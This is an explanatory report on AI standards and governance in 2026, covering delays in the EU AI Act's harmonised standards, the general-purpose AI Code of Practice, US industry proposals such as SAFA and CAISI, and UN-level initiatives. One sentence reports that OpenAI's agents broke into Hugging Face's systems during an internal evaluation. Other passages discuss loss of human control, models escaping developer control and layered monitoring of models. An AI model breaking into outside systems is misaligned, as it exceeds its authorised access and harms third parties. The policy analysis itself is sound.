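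This only partly answers the objection. People could still comment, but any mistake they found might not be corrected until the next edition. In the meantime, companies could be using the faulty text to show that they complied with the law.

The quality management draft, prEN 18286, was the first of the requested documents to reach public enquiry, which closed on 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The Commission then cited it in the *Official Journal*, and it has had legal effect since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

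The presumption of conformity covers only the quality management system. The recruitment company can now use EN 18286 to show that it has proper procedures and documentation, but it has no cited standard for showing that its training data, risk assessment or human oversight meets the law.

### The other drafts in late 2026

The other main drafts were well behind. CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and its cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), went to the members for enquiry in May 2026. DIN was still collecting German comments on the risk management draft in November. The planned dates in the table come from JTC 21's schedule as of late 2025.

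| Subject | Document | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited in October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In enquiry from May 2026; German consultation until 11 November |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In enquiry from May 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry planned for January 2026; still in development after July |
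| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry planned for February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Draft framework | Enquiry planned for February 2026 |
| Datasets, and bias | Two separate drafts | Working drafts expected around the start of 2026 |

According to a factsheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. Many of these are supporting documents, so the total is a poor measure of how close the standards on the Commission's ten subjects are to completion.

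### How the delay changed the law

The Act originally gave most high-risk systems until August 2026 to comply. AI systems built into products that already needed an outside assessment had until August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the requirements for high-risk systems start once standards and other support were ready, and by set dates at the latest.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that Parliament and the member countries adopted, set fixed dates. Most high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), less than a week before the first duties would have begun. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed standards and slow preparations by national authorities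 made compliance harder than expected.

Under the Commission's original idea, the duties would have waited for the standards. Many of the people drafting the standards work for companies that will have to comply, so those companies would have had a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates avoid this problem, but the duties may still take effect before some of the standards are ready.

The Commission could fill such a gap with its own common specifications. In February 2026 it said that it had no plan to do so but might issue guidance, and that it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Experts cited in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* urged the Commission to use the delay to write common specifications through a more open and participatory process.

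### Why the work overran

The original schedule was unrealistic because it allowed less than two years, while the Commission estimates that a harmonised standard takes six years on average to produce. JTC 21 then used up much of that time before it began drafting. DIN records 9 April 2024 as the start of the risk management project, almost a year after the request. JTC 21 adopted the proposal for the quality standard around September 2024, about seven months before the deadline.

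EN 18286 was quick for a European standard. CEN and CENELEC published it less than two years after JTC 21 adopted the proposal, and the Commission cited it less than three and a half years after its request.

Part of the late start was unavoidable. The Commission requested the standards more than a year before the Act took effect, hoping to give the committee more time, but the experts then had to plan standards for a law that legislators were still changing. The Commission replaced the request with an amended version in 2025.

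Consensus rules also contributed to the delay. The Joint Research Centre reported in 2024 that committee members had often struggled to agree on new projects and their scope, which strained the committee's decision-making. Disagreements continued during drafting, and in December 2025 the working group on risk management was still reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider its decisions.

The scope of the programme made this worse. JTC 21 had 37 activities related to the Act in 2024, plus projects the Commission had not requested. One of the unrequested projects, on the competence of professional AI ethicists, became a published standard while the risk management draft was still unfinished. The technical boards could have postponed unrelated projects much earlier than September 2025.

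Commission officials instead told the Copenhagen meeting that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. This has some support, since the group writing the dataset standard was still appealing for contributions in December 2025. But the Commission had set the deadline, so it had an interest in blaming the committee's capacity rather than the timetable.

The Commission's own checks also created extra work. In late 2025 it reviewed the cybersecurity draft and asked for so many improvements that the drafting team comprehensively rewrote it. The early review was probably still worthwhile, because in other fields the Commission had often rejected standards after outside consultants found problems at the end. For the AI standards it uses its own specialists, who can raise objections while a text is still easy to change. ANEC wants it to use its own specialists more generally.

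Even with more experts and simpler voting rules, the ten sets of standards would not have been ready by April 2025, though the delay might have been shorter. A frontier AI standard could run into the same problem if a government set the deadline before deciding what the standard had to achieve.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts, and the secretariat did not respond when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for one. The Observatory instead searched the internet, mainly LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they took part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Four worked for China's Huawei.

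Large companies can join the national standards body of every European country where they have a branch. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries who shared a line manager made very similar points, giving the appearance of a consensus.

The Commission, by contrast, told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. Two months before the launch, however, the Commission had acknowledged in written answers to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

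Neither count is reliable. People who advertise their work on LinkedIn may not be typical of the committee, and questionnaires cover only the people who answer them. The category of "independents" could also include consultants with clients in the industry. CEN and CENELEC could make an accurate count possible by publishing affiliations, but their online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

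In their reply to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC stressed that anyone may comment during the public enquiry. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. In October 2025, they had claimed that JTC 21 had the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation.

Smaller interests do have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and ANEC has experts in all the groups. The EU helps pay for this, giving on average €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC for all their work on standards, including AI. But commenting on a draft at the end gives a group less influence than being present while experts decide what it will say.

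The Commission argues that industry has to play a central part because the work is highly technical and companies are the main users of the standards. It also argues that agendas and minutes are not part of EU law, so the court ruling on free access to harmonised standards does not cover them. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had taken no position on such documents, and asked whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness. The Ombudsman's case page listed no outcome as of October 2026.

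### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025. No harmonised standard could have been ready by then, so the Act provided for a code of practice to be used until one was.

The Commission's AI Office began drafting the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with a meeting on 30 September 2024 and published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline set in the Act. Nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities, civil society and elsewhere joined the process. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and published three drafts for comment.

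The Code was drafted faster than JTC 21's standards mainly because the chairs controlled the text. They had to consider comments but did not need consensus among participants or a vote of national bodies. Their task was also easier in some respects, because the Code covers far fewer subjects and lets companies choose many of their own methods.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies that sign the chapter agree to:

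- write a framework for managing severe risks and keep it up to date;
- assess at least four risks for each model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation;
- decide whether the risks are acceptable before releasing the model, and send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision;
- use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models that are similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where no suitable evaluator is available;
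- protect model weights against the attackers named in a security goal, including insiders and criminal groups;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, with initial deadlines from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

The rules on incidents set reporting deadlines and specify who receives the reports, both of which were missing from companies' own procedures. The Code does much less to make danger thresholds comparable, because each company still defines its own risk levels and decides which to accept.

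Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and other companies had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the Commission has endorsed it, and under Article 55 of the Act, providers may rely on it to show compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. Meta did not sign, so it avoided the Code's specific commitments but must still meet the Act's underlying duties.

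Unlike a cited harmonised standard, the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. Signatories have a recognised way to explain their compliance, but the European Commission is freer to question it. The Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC will not change this, because it covers only high-risk systems.

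## Proposals for a US-led standards body for frontier AI

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it still have to satisfy a regulator. The United States had no federal equivalent in 2026, and its leading AI companies proposed several ways to set common standards for frontier models. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a US-led international forum, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American body to test models before release. In September, OpenAI proposed working through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models. By then, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a private body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

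| Proposal | Who would take part | Powers | Link to the US government | Route abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum | Governments, independent experts and others | Set standards, analyse risks, share AI with those that follow the rules | US leadership | Countries join to gain access |
| Hassabis's body | Frontier developers, federal agencies and national laboratories | Test models before release; later, keep those that fail off the US market | Federal oversight | Starting point for international standards |
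| OpenAI's September plan | CAISI, other countries' AI safety institutes and industry bodies | Write technical standards, without licensing or approving models | Runs through CAISI | Each government decides what to adopt |
| SAFA | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Set rules on testing, incidents and auditors; enforcement undecided | None planned | Not yet defined |

### Altman's forum

In the *Financial Times* on 1 July 2026, Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum for AI, soon after AI executives had discussed common standards with world leaders at a G7 summit in France. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards and provide impartial analysis of models' capabilities and risks. It would also make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow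 the rules". Altman wanted it to keep AI companies, including his own, from racing one another at the expense of safety.

Countries would get access to AI as a reward for complying with the standards. Altman named aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as precedents. The IAEA is the closest parallel to this arrangement, because its safety standards apply to the projects it assists. But a country with good AI models of its own would have less reason to comply, just as rich nuclear states can manage without the agency's help.

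Countries that depend on American models might also worry about how the United States would use its position. In June, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company restored Fable 5 around the time Altman's article appeared. Rules agreed by many governments could protect foreign customers from such sudden orders, but only if the United States agreed to be bound by them.

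It would be harder to enforce rules on the developers. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can examine an aircraft or a nuclear plant, while outsiders can barely see into the data centres where developers train frontier models. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, argued that the G7 should accept the companies' help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favoured stricter rules than Altman did, closer to those of the Federal Aviation Administration.

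### Hassabis's 30-day test

Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed starting with a national body. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* reports that this body could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation (an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members). The federal government would oversee either form.

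The body would use benchmarks to decide which models counted as frontier models. Developers would share each of these models with the body 30 days before release, so that it could test for security, biological and other threats and check how well the model's safeguards resisted circumvention. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security. The body would also encourage developers to publish technical details, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. Start-ups and universities with less capable models would be exempt.

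Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. This sequence reduces the risk of writing a bad test into law. But someone would have to decide when a test was good enough, and a developer whose model was likely to fail would have a strong reason to argue that the test wasn't ready.

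A month is short compared with a Common Criteria evaluation, which could take two years. The body could run tests it had already prepared, but it would have little time to investigate a surprising result, so it would need permanent staff and plenty of computing power. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A fixed levy on developers would be safer than a fee for each test because it would avoid the conflict of interest in the Common Criteria system.

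Hassabis hoped the American tests would lead to shared international standards. He stepped down from running Google's AI work in August, but remains chair of Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### OpenAI's plan for CAISI and the institutes

On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed a mechanism for linking national and international standards, along with common ways to measure AI progress and report incidents. OpenAI was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, its term for AI systems taking on more of the work of developing their successors. It said that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening yet and that nobody should pursue it until they could do so safely.

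The standards could measure how much research AI systems do on their own inside a company, and specify which automated research should trigger immediate human review. They could also define severity levels for incidents. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, reports that OpenAI wanted the incident standards to cover pre-release tests as well as real-world events. A reporting rule limited to released products would not have covered an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation.

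CAISI and national industry bodies would run the work, building on a network of AI safety institutes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists institutes in Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom, but none in China. OpenAI said the work should involve developers of open and closed models, independent experts and academics, and should not favour any country or company.

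OpenAI wrote that the resulting standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into law. Hassabis, by contrast, wanted tests that a model would eventually have to pass. OpenAI separately asked Congress to make safety requirements mandatory, so its objection was to making the international standards themselves binding.

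OpenAI cited aviation and financial stability as fields in which countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. ICAO lets countries opt out of its aviation standards, but those that do risk having their aircraft turned away abroad. AI standards that governments were free to ignore would need a similar consequence to have the same effect.

The institutes' main experience is in testing models. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits tests by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute with improvements to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI wants national institutes to establish shared methods and recognise evidence they trust, much like recognition under the Common Criteria. Kenya's institute, for example, could rely on a British test of a new model and spend its budget on risks that matter more in Kenya.

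The institutes would have to report their results in the same way to rely on one another's work. OpenAI suggests that assessors disclose which version of a system they tested, what tools it could use, how they tried to draw out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results. A reporting standard could be useful even before anyone agreed on a danger threshold.

OpenAI has also begun to work through more traditional channels. It says it takes part in SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, where some standards experts had earlier noticed its absence. It also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. Texts written by the foundation or the institutes could later go to SC 42 for adoption, as could the American INCITS standard on frontier AI risk. China has a vote in SC 42, so Chinese experts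 would have a say, but only after others had done most of the drafting.

OpenAI's argument for American leadership was partly geopolitical. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* quotes the company as saying that the United States could either shape the global framework or watch "a fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system" develop. This argument may persuade officials in Washington, but it gives other governments reason to suspect that the standards would also serve American interests.

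### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body, provisionally named SAFA, is still a plan, and no launch had been announced by early December. Most of what is known about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information.

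李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of that report, describes four planned functions:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

These would fill some of the gaps in the companies' own safety frameworks. The planners had not agreed whether SAFA should also test models. Some wanted it to add tests to those CAISI already runs, because they doubted CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders also questioned CAISI's technical expertise.

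If CAISI and SAFA tested the same model, a developer could promote the more favourable result. The two bodies could avoid this by dividing the work, with CAISI handling tests that need classified information and SAFA checking matters such as incident procedures. Congress could also give CAISI more money. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for making CAISI the federal government's main institution for frontier AI safety.

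SAFA's scope was also undecided. Meta and many developers of open-source models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but could be added later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set the benchmarks for which models needed assessment, so its founders could help decide when a competitor came under its rules.

The planners were discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, some of whom they had not yet approached. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Because the field has so few experts, SAFA may struggle to find leaders with no ties to the companies or agencies it deals with.

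Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier group whose founders include the same three companies, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. The person said companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution in response to public concern. SAFA could address that doubt by publishing results that embarrass one of its founders.

### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

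Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines their records and disciplines firms and individual brokers. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must submit its rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject many of them. A firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The industry pays for most of the day-to-day regulation, but the SEC can step in if FINRA is too lenient or treats a member unfairly.

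*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies based SAFA on FINRA but that its enforcement powers were not settled. Without an agency like the SEC behind it, SAFA would have much less power over its members. Suppose it found, two weeks before a major release, that a model's safeguards against biological misuse were too weak. The company could leave SAFA and release the model anyway, whereas a brokerage firm expelled from FINRA would lose most of its business with the public.

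The company might still stay, because leaving would alarm customers and politicians. Large buyers could also require SAFA membership in their contracts. But these pressures would be weakest when the company was losing to its competitors, which is also when it would have the most reason to cut corners.

The public would also lose a way to challenge the rules. If three companies agreed on a narrow definition of a serious incident, no agency could require a broader one. A smaller developer that thought SAFA had classified its model unfairly could not appeal to a public body, though it could try suing. An independent board and published reasons for each decision would help, but the companies could change those arrangements later.

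### A voluntary accord and bills in Congress

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled. 李 links this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, while Stan says the draft did not have enough support inside the administration, and both explanations could be true. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

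On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor should check them again. A committee of independent directors should then make sure the company fixes any problems.

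The accord is not legally binding. It sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and does not specify who the auditors are or what they must test. SAFA's plan to certify auditors could fill part of that gap. But the auditors' independence, which the accord promises, would depend on who chose them and controlled their work.

Meta and Nvidia signed even though their chief executives had publicly resisted more oversight, which suggests the accord was easy to accept. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post critical of the companies, argues that all the signatories already had these controls. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could lead to more demanding commitments, but they set no deadline.

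The government has also influenced releases by pressing developers to submit models for testing about a month beforehand, and OpenAI agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to partners the government had approved. Such requests can work quickly because there are so few developers. But other companies and countries can't see in advance what a model must do to be acceptable, as they could with a published standard.

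Congress had several competing AI safety proposals before it in autumn 2026. One was a private draft from Anthropic, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft builds on a framework that covers only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue over $500 million or an annual AI research budget over $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department.

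Outside evaluators would register with the department and regularly review each company. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to report it within 72 hours. A public body would thus supervise the evaluators, as the SEC supervises FINRA, even if a private organisation wrote the tests.

Under Anthropic's draft, however, the government would find it difficult to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model could foreseeably, and soon, cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Unless the department did so, the developer could release the model, whereas Hassabis's proposal would eventually require the developer to pass a test first.

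### Competitors, antitrust and China

Smaller companies fear that the largest developers will write rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needed guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Consistent with that position, Cohere later signed an international call for common technical standards alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

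The accord's text suggests that its measures might later become law. AI Central argues that if Congress copied them, the signatories would already comply, while smaller competitors would have to pay for new audit teams and board committees.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane had already responded to similar concerns in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He wrote that safety requirements should apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. He also argued that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because frontier developers currently set their own rules. He said OpenAI would build voluntary standards "with or without government support", but as a complement to law.

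Those exemptions would protect a start-up working far from the frontier. They would do less for a company like Cohere if its models improved enough to cross the threshold, because it would then have to follow rules its larger competitors had written. Lehane's argument about concentrated power applies much better to public regulation than to SAFA, which would have no public supervisor. Giving smaller developers and independent experts a vote on the threshold would address more of Gomez's complaint than an exemption would.

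Antitrust law could also limit what SAFA does. US law restricts agreements between competitors but generally allows joint work on technical standards. A shared form for reporting incidents would probably carry little legal risk. An agreement by three competitors to delay better models would be much riskier, because a court could treat it as a deal to limit competition. Lehane wants shared standards to cover when development should slow or stop, so this problem could arise early.

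Government involvement might help protect joint safety work from antitrust claims. Courts have sometimes shielded conduct supervised by the SEC from such claims, and Congress could write a specific exemption for safety agreements. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action by developers with government measures to slow progress when safety requires it. But AI Central reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, regards the companies' safety campaign as an attempt to shut out competitors. The commission's investigation of AI companies, made public on 30 September, reportedly concerns how they disclose and contain incidents involving their AI agents, not their work on joint standards.

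Neither SAFA nor CAISI has authority over Chinese developers. Hassabis's proposal would affect those that wanted to release frontier models in the United States, but would have little effect on those that sold mainly in China or had already published their models' weights. ITPro questioned why China would follow an American standards body, especially as the Chinese government wanted a global organisation open to every country.

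Proponents reply that the United States has to start somewhere and good standards could attract other countries. Lehane argued that the country needed credible standards at home before it could lead abroad. OpenAI also welcomed talks between the United States and China on AI risks, but trust was low. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September, Chinese state media described his call as a disguised attempt to hold back China, according to Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026).

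An American body could still reduce the risk from American models, which include many of the most capable. Its test methods could also be useful in China if it published them. But a standard that required American companies to delay releasing a model would be hard to maintain if a Chinese competitor could release a similar one without waiting.

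## Proposals for a UN-backed institution and other agreements between governments

Most governments would have little say in the rules of an American standards body. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway called for a broader international institution that members of the United Nations would create together. Governments also pursued other agreements that autumn, including a declaration with AI companies in Paris and talks between the United States and China.

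### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their appeal at UN headquarters in New York. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
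2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

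The first request is to companies, although a company can make a test mandatory only for itself. The signatories did not explicitly ask governments to require the tests by law.

The official page lists 22 people who signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Some news reports put the number of countries at 21 or 22, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

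The United States and China, which have direct authority over most frontier developers, did not sign. France, the United Kingdom, Japan and India were not among the original signatories either.

### What the institution would do

The signatories described the institution's three functions in a single sentence. They did not say whether its standards would cover test methods, danger thresholds or company procedures, or whether countries would have to follow them. They also did not specify its membership, voting rules or funding.

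Verification means checking that a developer or government is doing what it claims. Suppose American and Chinese developers agreed to delay any model that could break into well-defended computer systems. Each side would want evidence that the other had not continued in secret. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that, five days before the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly warned that isolated pauses nobody could verify would not solve the problem.

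An institution that only "enables" verification might not do the checking itself. If it sent its own inspectors, it would need the right to enter laboratories and data centres. It could instead supply verification methods to national AI safety institutes. Governments would then keep more control, but other countries would have to trust each institute's reports on its own country's companies.

The institution's third function would be to bring governments together when a model became dangerous enough to concern all of them. For example, if Britain's AI Security Institute found that a new model had crossed an agreed threshold for hacking, the proposed institution could call an urgent meeting. Governments could compare evidence, warn hospitals and power companies, and discuss whether the developer should delay the release. But the signatories did not say who would decide whether a model had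 crossed a threshold, whether developers would have to report models they used only internally, or what governments could do after they met.

These functions would have to develop in a certain order. Governments can't meet about a crossed threshold until they have agreed on one, and they can't apply a threshold without a reliable way to measure the capability it covers.

Stubb and Støre held an online meeting on 28 October to discuss next steps. Leaders from 31 countries took part, and experts from interested countries were to study possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot scheme for sharing incident reports, including near misses, as aviation authorities do. Governments could begin this before agreeing on a threshold.

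### Guterres's deadline

Guterres welcomed the Call the day it launched and repeated its request for UN members to explore an institution. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reports that he also encouraged frontier developers and AI safety institutes to work with the UN's scientific panel on AI.

He became more specific in November. At a summit in Barbados on the 23rd, he urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls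 for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Guterres can't make governments meet this deadline, and he will leave office long before it passes. He said he would advise his successor to make the matter a priority, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*, but UN members had not yet chosen a successor.

### The vote in the General Assembly

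In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while Russian reports give 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

The draft supports the UN's existing scientific panel and dialogue on AI, and affirms the UN's central role in discussing its non-military uses. None of these reports suggests that the draft would create the institution that Finland and Norway proposed. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and China, India and Brazil voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

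The United States and the European Union objected to Russia's draft resolution. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said in CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) that Western countries particularly disliked the passages on sharing technology and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI. Because Russia sponsored the draft, his explanation may be incomplete. The president of the European Commission had signed the Call two months earlier, so the EU's objection to this text did not mean that it opposed every UN role.

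The result suggests how difficult it would be to create an institution by vote. Excluding abstentions, 58% of the countries that voted supported the draft, which is enough for an ordinary resolution. But the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for important questions, including budgetary ones, so a new body funded from the UN's regular budget would need 91 votes if the same number of countries voted.

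### What the UN already has

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025. The panel's experts assess research so that every country can work from the same evidence, but they do not set policy. In September they published their first thematic brief, on AI safety and loss of human control. They warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The dialogue gives all governments a place to discuss AI, but it has no procedure for adopting technical standards.

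At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, government and industry experts draft standards called Recommendations. A Recommendation with policy or regulatory implications normally passes only if no member country at the approval meeting opposes it. A safety threshold for frontier AI would almost certainly have such implications, so the United States or China could block it alone. Purely technical Recommendations can take a faster route, on which a single objection is not enough to prevent approval. A common format for reporting AI test results might qualify for this route.

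| UN body | What it can adopt | Vote needed | Effect on countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Assessments of research | None by governments | Advice only |
| Global dialogue | No technical standards | None | Discussion only |
| ITU | Technical standards | No opposition, if the text has policy implications | Voluntary unless national law requires them |
| General Assembly | Resolutions | A majority, or two-thirds on important questions | Generally not binding |
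| Security Council | Binding decisions on threats to peace | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Members must comply |

The Security Council could in theory make a frontier AI standard compulsory. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain each have a veto, and American and Chinese representatives took opposite positions when the council discussed AI in September. CNews reports that the US representative strongly opposed both global governance of AI and handing responsibility to international organisations. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said this position would help some major powers preserve their technological lead through monopoly.

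Governments could instead negotiate a treaty to create an institution, as they did for ICAO and the IAEA. The treaty could set the institution's voting rules and so avoid the ITU's blocking rule, but it would bind only the countries that join.

### The Paris call

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. Unlike the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, the resulting declaration was signed by companies as well as governments.

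The official lists of signatories changed as more joined. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out one of the companies, Sakana AI.

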